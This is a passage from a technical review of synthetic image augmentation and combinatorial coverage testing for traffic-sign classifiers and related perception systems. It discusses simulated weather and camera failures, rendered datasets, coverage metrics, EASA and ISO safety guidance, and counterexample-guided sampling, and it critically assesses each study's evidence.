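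Road signs carry reflective foil, so at night they shine in the headlights while everything around them is dark. To simulate this, the program adds another layer, a reflection mask $R(p)$. The mask starts at 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere, and the program lowers it wherever dirt covers the foil.

This example uses three pixels from an image of a stop sign, with invented brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255. One pixel shows a clean part of a white letter (200), another shows a part of the same letter where dirt will land (200), and the third shows a wall behind the sign (150).

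The dirt has an opacity of 0.5 and a brightness of 60, so the second pixel drops to $0.5\cdot200+0.5\cdot60=130$. Its reflection value $R$ also drops to 0.5. The program then adds night as a colour layer of brightness 10. Suppose this layer's opacity is $0.8\,(1-R)$, which is 0 on the clean letter, 0.4 on the dirty part and 0.8 on the wall. Finally, steam covers the whole lens with an opacity of 0.5. By day the steam would be a light grey of about 200, but at night it has less light to scatter, so the program uses a brightness of 60.

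| After | Clean letter | Dirty letter | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Dirt on the sign | 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Darkness | 200 | 82 | 38 |
| Steam on the lens | 130 | 71 | 49 |

The dirty part of the letter is now closer in brightness to the wall than to the clean part, so the letter may look broken to a classifier. If the program had added the darkness before the dirt, the dirty part would have had a brightness of 130 instead of 82 before the steam, and the dirt would have glowed in the headlights. If the program had used the daytime colour for steam, the wall would have come out at 119, about as bright as on a dull afternoon.

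A generic brightness operation cannot produce this picture because it darkens both the sign and the wall. ChatGPT also wrongly darkened both when Jöckel and Seifert asked it for a night version.

### Drawing the conditions from weather records

The layers determine how a combination looks, but not how often it should appear. Jöckel and Kläs answer this with a graph of influences, in which time affects weather and light, and location affects road type and shade. The program draws a time $t$ from statistics on when people drive, then a place $g$ from traffic data for that time, then the weather $w$ from historical records for that time and place. From all of these it draws the strengths $q$ of the deficits:

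$$p(t,g,w,q)=p(t)\;p(g\mid t)\;p(w\mid g,t)\;p(q\mid t,g,w)$$

The weather data comes from Germany's weather service and the road data from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Experts estimate the probabilities where there are no records, for instance on how dirty signs get. The program saves each image with the conditions drawn for it and simulated readings from other sensors, such as a rain sensor.

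This scheme rules out contradictory conditions, such as sun behind a sign at midnight or rain on a sign under a dry-weather sky, which would occur regularly if deficits were drawn independently from a list. Its main purpose, however, is testing. If the simulated conditions occur as often as they do on German roads, accuracy on the altered images estimates accuracy on those roads.

For training, however, the classifier may need examples of rare conditions, such as heavy rain at night with a dirty lens, which realistic draws will seldom contain. Jöckel and Kläs planned a second mode in which an engineer picks the deficits and the program finds a plausible time, place and weather for them, but they had not built it in 2019. They had also not checked which density of streaks corresponds to, say, 4 millimetres of rain, or whether simulated deficits impair a classifier as much as real ones. Without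 these checks, the weather records make the frequency of rain realistic, but its effect may not be.

### Later results from the same group

In a 2023 leaflet, Fraunhofer IESE offers the method for improving training data, testing robustness and creating representative test data. Neither 2019 paper includes an experiment showing that the method improves training data. Jöckel and colleagues show altered images and describe how they made them, but they do not retrain a classifier.

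The group later trained a classifier on augmented images in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). They used nine deficits, adding haze and splitting backlight into natural and artificial. They applied each deficit to the training images at low, medium and high strength, which gave 409,440 images. For the test images, they drew from 2.7 million realistic combinations of time, place and weather. All images from one approach to a sign got the same conditions, except for motion blur and artificial backlight, which could change during the approach.

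The classifier got 91.7 per cent of the altered test images right. This is far below the 99.46 per cent achieved in 2011, but that result came from a different network and different test images. Groß and colleagues did not train a second classifier on unaltered images, so the experiment cannot show whether the augmentation helped. The comparison would have taken little work, since they already had everything they needed for it.

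They instead wanted to know how far a car can trust its classifier when it sees the same sign several times. On series of ten images, the classifier was wrong 7.89 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

If errors on successive images were independent, the car could multiply their probabilities, and two images with an error probability of 8 per cent each would have only a 0.64 per cent chance of both being wrong. Groß and colleagues tested this calculation and found that it badly underestimated the error. A stain on the lens spoils every image taken as the car approaches a sign, so further images add much less information than they would if the stain moved. An engineer who alters each image in a series independently would miss this effect and overestimate how much repeated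 images improve safety.

In their own method, Groß and colleagues use a decision tree to group cases by the conditions and by how consistent the classifier's recent answers were, and then calculate an upper limit for the error in each group. For 65.9 per cent of cases, the method could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. This guarantee is based on altered images, so it applies on the road only if real rain and dirt affect the classifier as the simulated kinds do. Groß and colleagues expect this because the images look realistic, but they did not test it on photographs of real bad weather.

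### Thirteen ways for a camera to fail

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, based their list of faults on the parts of the camera rather than on road conditions. They used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering method that identifies how each part of a device can fail and how each failure affects the output. For a camera, the parts are the lens, the colour filter over the sensor, the sensor, and the processor that turns the sensor's signal into a picture. This approach makes it easier to argue that the list is complete, because a camera has a limited number of parts, while no comparable list exists of everything that can happen on a road.

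Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues at the University of Florence applied the list to traffic signs in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (2023). They simulated 13 failures in 103 settings. They overlaid pictures on the sign to imitate dirt (36 settings), a broken lens (15), raindrops (5), ice (4), and condensation and banding (3 each). They used image operations to produce blur, noise, black pixels and wrong brightness, and converted images to grey to simulate a missing colour filter. Unlike the Fraunhofer program, theirs applies one failure at a time and reuses the same dirt pictures for every sign.

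They retrained AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2, all pretrained on ImageNet, using GTSRB and a Belgian and an Italian dataset of traffic signs. They trained each network twice on each dataset, once on the clean photographs with common augmentation (changes of size and position), and once on the clean photographs plus all 103 altered versions, without common augmentation.

The versions that had trained on failures did better on every failure. They also did better on clean photographs. The best networks made the following numbers of errors there:

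| Collection | Clean test images | Errors with common augmentation | Errors with camera failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| Italian signs | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Belgian signs | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

Atif and colleagues' comparison does not justify their conclusion that their augmentation beats the common kind even when the camera works perfectly, because the training sets differed greatly in size. The altered set held 104 versions of every photograph, and both kinds of classifier went through their training set ten times. The networks trained on camera failures therefore had 104 times as many training steps, and some of their improvement on clean images may come from longer training.

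The ordinary classifiers appear not to have finished learning. Atif and colleagues sorted the signs into nine broad categories, eight of which occur in GTSRB, so a classifier presumably never had to tell a 30 speed limit from an 80. On this easier task, their best ordinary network made 82 errors on GTSRB. The 2011 committee made about 68 on a test set of nearly the same size, and it had to distinguish all 43 classes. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary networks the same number of training steps, with newly shifted and resized copies of the images at each step.

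The gains on failures are larger and harder to attribute to training time, but the test images use the same 103 settings as the training images, including the same 36 pictures of dirt. A network can learn to ignore those particular stains without learning to handle others. Testing with a dozen dirt pictures held out of training would have shown how much of the gain carries over to new dirt.

### Too much light, and other failures that training did not cure

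To simulate brightness failures, Atif and colleagues multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.1, which makes an image almost black, to 15, which makes it almost white. The ordinary classifiers handled factors between 0.3 and 1.5 but became much less accurate outside that range. Training on images with failures largely fixed the problem for darkened images. Accuracy on the Belgian and Italian signs still fell seriously at factors above 1.5, though less than before.

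The difference probably arises because darkening preserves more of the image than overexposure does. Multiplying pixel values by 0.1 compresses 256 brightness levels into about 26, which still leaves an outline and a symbol that a network can detect. Multiplying by 15 turns every pixel above 17 completely white, and training cannot recover the lost detail. The overexposed right-of-way sign that the committee misclassified in 2011 had the same problem. A better camera or exposure control may therefore help more with glare than augmentation does. Atif and colleagues plan to add a detector that discards images too damaged to classify.

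Noise reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks most sharply. On GTSRB, InceptionV3 did no better than guessing (one in eight) at noise levels of 0.6 and above, while the networks with failure training stayed above 90 per cent at levels below 1. Ice remained hard for all the networks. In the worst ice setting, accuracy on the Italian signs was 89.4 per cent even after training on that setting, because the ice covered large parts of the sign.

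Atif and colleagues also trained MobileNetV2 on the Italian signs with one failure at a time. For almost every failure, training on that same failure helped most. Adding dirt to the training images raised the lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74 to 96 per cent. The exception was condensation, where training on images of a broken lens helped more than training on images of condensation. So training on one failure can help with another that looks similar, as Mintun and colleagues would expect, but a team can't rely on this to cover failures it leaves out.

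Of the single failures, the broken lens also improved accuracy on clean photographs the most. Training with it added 3.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.3 points from all 13 failures together. Scratches and black areas hide parts of the sign, which may force the network to use the rest. The gain may also come from extra training steps, because this training set was 16 times as large as the clean one. Atif and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a tool that marks which parts of an image influenced the answer. In four examples, the network trained with failures relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary network relied on many weak ones. Four examples are too few to settle the matter, and they were selected from images that only the network trained with failures classified correctly.

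### Building the scene instead of editing the photograph

Even with better layers, editing a photograph can only cover up the light that fell on the sign when the picture was taken. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024), in *Synset Signset Germany*, instead build the whole scene on a computer and render it, as in an animated film. Their 105,500 images show 211 German signs, 500 images of each, including signs introduced only in 2020 that hardly any photograph collection covers.

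Most of the pipeline is rule-based. The light comes from 327 environment maps, panoramas that record brightness in every direction, and the program rotates each one at random. In three quarters of the scenes, it places a tree that may cast a shadow on the sign. It then simulates a camera with exposure errors, lens flare, noise and motion blur. Only the wear on the signs is learned. A generative model trained on photographs of more than 200 worn signs adds scratches, dirt and the remains of stickers.

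Every image comes with a record of all these settings, and this makes a kind of measurement possible that photographs rarely allow. Let $s_i$ stand for everything in scene $i$ except one parameter $v$, such as the height of the sun, and let $r(s_i,v)$ be the rendered image. The accuracy at each value is

$$A(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(r(s_i,v))=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $A$ falls as the sun sinks, the sun is responsible, because nothing else has changed. Photographs from noon and dusk would also differ in traffic, in exposure and in which signs they happen to show.

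Sielemann and colleagues have so far published this measurement for one parameter, motion blur. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on GTSRB and tested it on rendered signs with no blur, medium blur and strong blur. Its robustness, a level of correct answers that they certify with statistical tests, fell from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.84. They also measured the share of the evidence for each answer that lay on the sign rather than in the background, which fell faster, from 0.74 to 0.63 to 0.58. The classifier may have relied more on the background as the sign became less clear, but blur also smears the sign's edges into its surroundings, which could account for part of the drop.

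Motion blur makes little use of the rendered scene, since the program adds it to the finished image and could add it to a photograph just as easily. The sun, shadows and exposure would better demonstrate the use of a rendered scene, but their analysis is still to come. Night would be harder to simulate because the renderer does not model the signs' reflective foil, so the signs do not light up in the headlights. The Fraunhofer group's reflection mask is meant to add this effect.

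The rendered images were good training data for recognizing real signs. Sielemann and colleagues trained a newer network, ConvNeXt-Small, on one collection at a time and tested it on the others, using the 43 classes that all of them share. CATERED is an older collection of signs from a driving simulator. The rendered signs come in two versions, one made with Cycles, a renderer that traces individual paths of light, and one with OGRE, which is faster and simpler.

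| Training images | Accuracy on GTSRB | Accuracy on rendered signs (Cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Rendered signs (Cycles) | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Rendered signs (OGRE) | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% |

A network trained on rendered images, without photographs of German signs, classified 98.3 per cent of real German signs correctly, 22 points more than after training on the older simulator's images. Sielemann and colleagues attribute the gain to the realistic wear on the rendered signs. More exact lighting added little, since the simpler renderer's images gave nearly the same accuracy. Rendering therefore looks like a sensible way to start for signs that are too new or too rare to photograph in quantity.

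At 98.3 per cent accuracy, the network trained on rendered images still misclassifies 17 in 1,000 real signs, compared with one in 1,000 for the network trained on GTSRB. Sielemann and colleagues did not report results for training on rendered and real images together, which is how most teams would use them. The network trained on GTSRB lost more than ten points when tested on the rendered signs. It may be unable to handle their shadows, night scenes and steep angles, or the drop could merely reflect slight differences in appearance between rendered and photographed signs. Tests on GTSRB cannot show which explanation is right, because its photographs include no night scenes.

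## Covering combinations of light, weather and camera state

Atif and colleagues degraded each training image with a single camera failure. On the road, such failures also occur in bad light and bad weather, and a lens stain that is harmless at noon may hide a sign at night. Even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than a team can photograph, so engineers need a way to choose which to include and to measure what they have left out.

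Software testers face the same problem, because a program with many settings can fail at one particular combination of them. They use combinatorial testing, which covers every small combination of settings, such as every pair, but not necessarily every complete combination. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied this method to images for detection and segmentation models in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (2020). A pedestrian detector has to work for people of different sizes in different clothes, at different junctions, at different times of day and in different weather. They point out that nobody can build a test set with every combination of these conditions. They describe the conditions in a structured domain model, use it to design and analyse datasets, and expect to extend a test set as new conditions are identified.

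### Seventy-three pairs in sixteen images

A condition space for pictures of a stop sign might have four kinds of light (day, dusk, night, low sun), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow), three camera states (clean lens, dirty lens, poor focus) and three distances (near, middle, far). This gives $4\cdot4\cdot3\cdot3=144$ complete combinations, but only 73 pairs of values from two different factors: 16 for light and weather, 9 for camera and distance, and 12 for each of the other four pairings.

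Each image contains six of these pairs. No plan can manage with fewer than 16 images, because light and weather alone form 16 pairs and an image shows only one of them. Sixteen are enough, as this plan shows:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | clean, near | dirty, middle | unfocused, far | clean, far |
| Dusk | dirty, far | clean, far | clean, near | unfocused, middle |
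| Night | unfocused, far | clean, far | clean, middle | dirty, near |
| Low sun | clean, middle | unfocused, near | dirty, far | clean, far |

Each row and column contains all three camera states and all three distances, and the table includes all nine pairings of camera state and distance.

For a dataset $D$, let $D^t$ be the set of combinations of $t$ condition values that appear in it, and let $\mathcal{U}^t$ be the set of all valid ones. The t-way coverage is

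$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}.$$

The plan covers all 73 pairs, so its 2-way coverage is 100 per cent. A collection of clear daytime photographs covers only 22 of them, or 30 per cent, even if it includes every camera state and distance.

The definition requires deciding which combinations are valid. A low sun doesn't dazzle a camera through thick fog, so an engineer would probably strike that pair out, leaving 72. Deleting the image that shows it would also remove the only picture of a dirty lens under a low sun and the only one of a dirty lens in fog. Giving a dirty lens to two other images, dusk in fog and low sun in clear weather, restores both pairs, and 15 images then cover every valid pair. Where experts can't say which combinations are possible, Christensen and colleagues derive the boundary between valid and invalid conditions from recorded data. They place a zone around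 each recorded condition and count a new one as valid if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. This method is weak for rare weather, since a real combination that nobody has recorded may fall outside the boundary.

A second measure compares two datasets with each other. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use set-difference coverage, the share of the combinations in a target set $T$ that are missing from a source set $S$:

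$$SDCC^t(T,S)=1-\frac{|T^t\cap S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

If the clear daytime photographs are the training set and the 16 planned images are the test set, 51 of the 73 test pairs never occur in training, so the value is 0.70. Swapping the two sets gives a value of 0, because the planned images contain every pair found in the daytime photographs.

### When a plan beats chance

Suppose a program draws each condition independently and uniformly at random instead of following the plan. A pair with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ images with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and summing this over all 73 pairs gives the expected number covered. Sixteen random images cover about 54 pairs on average, while a hundred have about a 97 per cent chance of covering all 73. Random sampling therefore needs about six times as many images as the plan to be nearly sure of covering every pair.

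Saving 84 images is worth spending an afternoon on a covering table if each image requires a drive to a foggy valley or a person to check its label. It isn't worth the time if a program draws rain and dirt on existing photographs. GTSRB has about 39,000 training photographs, and a program that alters each one at random will almost certainly produce all 144 complete combinations many times in a single pass.

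This reasoning assumes even draws. Jöckel and Kläs drew their conditions from weather records, and under realistic frequencies some combinations are very rare. For one with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the number of draws that gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at all is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000.$$

A full pass over GTSRB would contain about 39 examples of this combination, which may be too few to learn from. A covering plan would guarantee that the combination appears, but so would raising its probability, which is easier. When synthetic images are easy to produce, the main decisions are therefore which conditions to include and how often to draw each one. A covering plan is more useful when images are few or hard to produce, which is more often true of test sets than of training sets. For continuous quantities such as fog density, schemes such as Halton sampling can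 spread the draws more evenly than random sampling does.

### Covered and uncovered digits

This counting doesn't show that a classifier does worse on combinations it hasn't seen. Cody and colleagues tested that on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees.

Cody and colleagues described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has (in four levels), and its region on a map. To make the map, they trained a second network to compress images, reduced its output to two dimensions, and divided the result into 25 squares. Images that the network encodes similarly land near one another. They called a rotated image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values was missing from the upright digits.

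| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

Uncovered images were much harder at every angle. This is useful for building a demanding test set, but the way coverage is defined may explain part of the difference. One of the four factors is the correct label, so a rotated 7 counts as uncovered when it falls in a part of the map where no upright 7 did. Such an image probably looks like another digit, so poor accuracy on it would be unsurprising.

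Accuracy on covered images falls from 96 to 21 per cent, although every one of their pairs occurs in training. Covering the listed factors gives little protection when the factor that changes, here the angle, isn't on the list. Cody and colleagues found the same. Without the map, which was the only factor that responded to rotation, coverage and error had no correlation.

Even with the map, the more natural of the two set differences predicted errors poorly. The share of test pairs missing from training was 0.07 both at 15 degrees, where the network got 95 per cent right, and at 75 degrees, where it got 20 per cent right. The share of training pairs missing from the test images did rise steadily, from 0.04 at 15 degrees to 0.28 at 90 degrees. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), a later study of six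 non-image datasets, acknowledges that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset. Replacing the original features with learned ones made coverage a better predictor of errors in 10 of 18 comparisons and a worse one in 3.

Coverage matters for augmentation if a training set with wider coverage produces a better classifier. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the wider training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and accuracy on covered images rose from 75 to 85 per cent. But the second network had a third more training images and had trained on one of the three test angles, so its higher accuracy would be expected even without a theory of coverage.

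In their last experiment, they took the network trained on upright digits and trained it further on rotated ones, choosing only uncovered images. Its accuracy did not improve. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. When they drew the added images from every map region that contained an uncovered image, the mixture gave better results than the random sample. Isolated unusual cases seem to distort what the network learns, while examples from the whole surrounding region help. A team that finds no pictures of dirty lenses in fog should therefore add fog and dirt at many strengths rather than train on the missing combination by itself.

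### Failures that need three conditions

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide. A classifier may handle night with rain, night with a dirty lens, and rain with a dirty lens, but fail when all three are present. The 16-image plan contains 62 of the 168 possible triples, or 37 per cent. Covering all of them takes 48 images, a third of the full 144, so the saving shrinks quickly as $t$ grows. Testers of ordinary software have found that most faults involve at most two to four settings, but a neural network has no comparable list of settings, so the finding may not carry over.

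One response is to measure accuracy under at most two alterations at a time and predict it for larger combinations. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, tested five models this way, including a GTSRB traffic-sign classifier with 97.6 per cent accuracy on clean images. They altered the sign images with darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure. Three alterations with six severity levels each, including zero, give 216 settings. They tested the 91 settings with at most two alterations and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict accuracy on the other 125.

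Alterations often interact, so multiplying the accuracies under each one may not predict the accuracy under a combination. If three alterations acted independently, separate accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give an expected accuracy of $0.9\cdot0.8\cdot0.7=0.504$ under all three. Arif and colleagues therefore measure the pairs and let the forest learn the interactions. Across the five models, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and the average over a group of settings was off by less than 7 per cent. The forest also learned more from single and paired alterations than from the same number of settings drawn at random.

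Ten points is a wide margin for a sign classifier. The method can find the regions of fog and darkness that need a proper test, but it can't replace that test. Arif and colleagues also concede that it may go wrong where three alterations interact in a way that doesn't appear in any pair, which is the case the objection is about. They suggest running a modest number of three-way tests when a team suspects such an interaction.

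Averages can also hide how many inputs fail under at least one combination. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested each of 1,500 questions about pictures with 20 altered images, 20 altered texts and all 400 combinations of the two. For two versions of the Qwen model, among questions that had passed all 40 tests with a single alteration, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, but 29 and 26 per cent of those questions failed at least one. Even among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14 and 11 per cent failed at some milder one. These figures do not transfer directly to classifiers, because half of the alterations were changes to the question's text, such as typing errors.

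Wan and Wang then asked how best to spend 25 tests per question, and counted the share of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering plan | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

The covering plan did better than chance but worse than every other method. Even the best of 64 covering plans found fewer vulnerable questions than testing the strongest alterations first. Pairwise coverage spreads tests evenly, whereas failures cluster, so a team with records of an earlier classifier's mistakes should use those records first. A covering plan makes most sense for a first test of a new system, when no such records exist and the team doesn't yet know which conditions are severe.

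### What safety guidance asks of the data

Regulators have started to ask for coverage explicitly. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, requires developers to show that their data are complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the two requirements differ. Complete data contain the combinations of conditions that the operational design domain allows, and EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the domain's parameters in its objective LM-16. Representative data follow the distribution that the developer has specified for each parameter.

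Another objective, DA-04, applies these quality requirements to all training, validation and test data and requires developers to record where the data came from. A team that draws rain onto images or generates night scenes would presumably have to record which images it altered and how. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for either property, so developers have to propose and defend their own.

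The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), its preliminary version, ISO/PAS 21448, requires manufacturers to identify triggering events, such as poor weather or bad reflections, that could lead to hazardous behaviour, and to assess their effect. Those events can then serve as test scenarios. ISO/PAS 21448 lists examples of what to consider when testing perception but does not specify how to carry out the tests, so a manufacturer that uses synthetic rain has to make its own case that the rain is good enough. Hoss and colleagues are wary of relying on simulation and regard real-world tests as pivotal, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce.

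ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the automotive framework to AI in road vehicles and gives datasets their own safety requirements. The automotive and aviation approaches complement each other for an augmented training set. The automotive list of triggering events determines which conditions belong in the condition space, and the aviation definition of completeness determines how thoroughly the images have to combine them.

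### Aircraft on a collision course

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, applied the representativeness requirement to two neural networks that warn pilots of a collision, one advising climbs and descents and the other turns. The networks take a few numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's relative altitude and the time until the two come closest, rather than images. The case therefore shows how to check data, but has no bearing on how well image classifiers perform. The data are easier to check than a road-sign dataset in one important respect, because every row includes its conditions, whereas GTSRB's files record neither weather nor light.

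The data came from earlier simulations, with 1.97 million rows for each network. For each parameter, the researchers first need a target distribution $P$. They prefer to take it from real operations, then from representative simulations, then from a physical argument, and last from expert judgement. In this demonstration they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They divide the parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and check how many contain data. Then they measure how far the data's distribution $Q$ departs from the target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

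$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This measure is zero when the distributions match and grows when the data underrepresent values that are common in the target. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or above as a failure. They use Cramér's V as a cross-check. They had planned to use the chi-squared test, which EASA mentions, but the data had so many rows that the test rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly.

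The time to closest approach filled every bin and had a divergence of 0.0002. Relative altitude filled 89.65 per cent of its bins but had a divergence of 1.04. Most of the simulated encounters had an altitude difference within 500 feet, while the target spread them over 2,800 feet in either direction.

Coverage and representativeness are distinct, but this example, which Stefani and colleagues take as proof, is weaker evidence than it looks. About a tenth of the altitude bins were empty, which inflates the divergence, and Cramér's V rated the same data "good". All four parameters with no empty bins also matched their targets. The researchers add that the target distribution may be wrong, because real encounters probably do concentrate at small altitude differences. This kind of assessment depends on the accuracy of the assumed distribution, so a team that guesses how often its cars drive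 in fog will have the same problem.

### Even coverage against realistic proportions

To illustrate the conflict, suppose 80 per cent of driving is in clear weather, 15 per cent in rain, 4 per cent in fog and 1 per cent in snow. A test set with equal numbers of each has perfect weather coverage, but its divergence from the real proportions is 0.75, which Stefani and colleagues would rate a failure. A test set of 400 images in the real proportions has a divergence of zero but contains only four images of snow.

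Suppose a classifier reads 99 per cent of signs correctly in clear weather, 96 in rain, 80 in fog and 60 in snow. It scores 97.4 per cent on the representative set and 83.8 on the even one. Only the first figure estimates how often the car will misread a sign over a year, but the even set has enough images of fog and snow to show that the classifier is dangerous in those conditions.

A team can have both by testing evenly and weighting afterwards. If $A(c)$ is the accuracy under condition $c$ and $P(c)$ is how often that condition occurs, then

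$$A_{\text{road}}=\sum_c P(c)\,A(c)$$

recovers 97.4 per cent from the even test set, and the separate values of $A(c)$ remain available for the safety argument. For training, nothing obliges a team to match the proportions of the road in the first place, although too many foggy images may cost some accuracy in clear weather. A regulator that asks for representative training data will want to hear the reason for the departure.

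Pairwise coverage requires only one image per pair, and adding one picture of a dirty lens in snow hardly changes the proportions of a large dataset. The conflict remains if the images must also show reliability, because one image gives almost no information about it. Even 300 images without an error only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), a companion paper on completeness by the same group, restricts the check to combinations that are physically plausible and relevant to safety, which keeps their number manageable. The group acknowledges that covering a region only exercises the system there and doesn't verify its behaviour. The demonstration also used a small set of parameters, so the step meant to make large condition spaces manageable has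 not yet been tried on one.

### Filling the gaps with generated images

Once a team knows which combinations are missing, it can try to generate them. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose a method for vehicle perception that starts from the system's requirements and combines the search for coverage gaps with synthetic data. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues apply combinatorial coverage to the internal coordinates of a generative model, which yields diverse and rare test images. Arif and colleagues point out that these coordinates may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as fog.

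The most informative experiment so far is in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran et al., 2026), which filled gaps in test data but trained no classifier on the generated images. The method first labels each image, for example as day or night, by checking which of two short descriptions a vision-language model matches to it more closely. It then looks for under-represented conditions whose images cluster together inside the network under test, assuming that such conditions affect the network's answers. Finally, a generative model turns day images into night images, and a statistical check compares them with the few real night images.

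One of their two tests used a classifier that decides whether a photograph from a wildlife camera contains an animal. At night these cameras record grey infrared images. The researchers cut the test set down to 864 day images and 100 night images, and compared a classifier trained on day images only with one trained on both. The scores are F1 scores, which combine missed animals and false alarms, with 1 as the best value:

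| Test images | Trained on day | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 |
| Generated night | 0.100 | 0.452 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 |
| Reduced test set | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| Reduced set plus generated night | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| Full set with real night | 0.603 | 0.645 |

A buyer using the reduced test set would have chosen the classifier that is nearly useless at night. Adding generated night images reversed the choice, and the scores came close to those on real photographs. The second test, of an object detector on street scenes, also led to the right choice, though by smaller margins.

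The generated images were so accurate because the generator had learned from real night photographs taken by the same cameras. A team without night images couldn't have trained it. Hashemi and colleagues also tested a poorer substitute, a generator trained on street scenes. On its night images, the day-only classifier scored 0.282 instead of 0.073, and its disadvantage shrank from 37 points to 6. Their statistical check flagged these images as a bad match. The check was less useful for the street-scene detector, because it also rejected images from the wildlife generator that gave almost the same scores as real night images.

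Rain and snow were harder. The labelling step found only 72 per cent of the rainy images, compared with 98 per cent of the night images in the same street scenes. The generator mostly darkened the sky and the overall tone, without adding wet roads or umbrellas. For these conditions, Hashemi and colleagues report that the images passed the statistical check, but they report no comparison of model scores on generated and real bad weather. The evidence that generated images can fill a gap is therefore good for night, where the team already had real examples to learn from, but weak for the kinds of weather for which sign classifiers most often lack images.

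## Searching for the conditions a model gets wrong

A covering plan uses as many images for conditions the classifier already handles as for those it gets wrong. An engineer can instead add only counterexamples, the generated images on which the current model fails. In the main early experiment with counterexamples, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues at Berkeley compared four ways of sampling one condition space. Their model was an object detector, which draws a box around each car it finds, and all their images were synthetic, so the results apply to sign classifiers only by analogy.

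### Fourteen numbers per picture

The image generator pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Fourteen numbers determine each image: one selects the background, three select the car models, six place up to three cars on the road, and four set brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each background, a person marks where cars may stand and how large they should look at the near and far ends of that area. Because the program places the cars, it can output the correct bounding boxes, and nobody has to label the images.

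A sampler picks a point $m$ in this space, the generator draws the picture, and the detector looks for cars. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box makes up more than half of the area that the two cover together. With $TP$ correct boxes, $FP$ boxes that match no car and $FN$ missed cars, the scores are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

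A picture is a counterexample if either score is below 0.75. No picture has more than three cars, so missing one car is enough to make a picture a counterexample. The program keeps the counterexamples, together with the numbers that produced them, and discards the rest.

### Four ways to pick the next picture

Uniform random sampling gives every point in the space the same chance of being chosen, so the samples form some clusters and leave some gaps. The other three samplers are designed to improve on uniform sampling.

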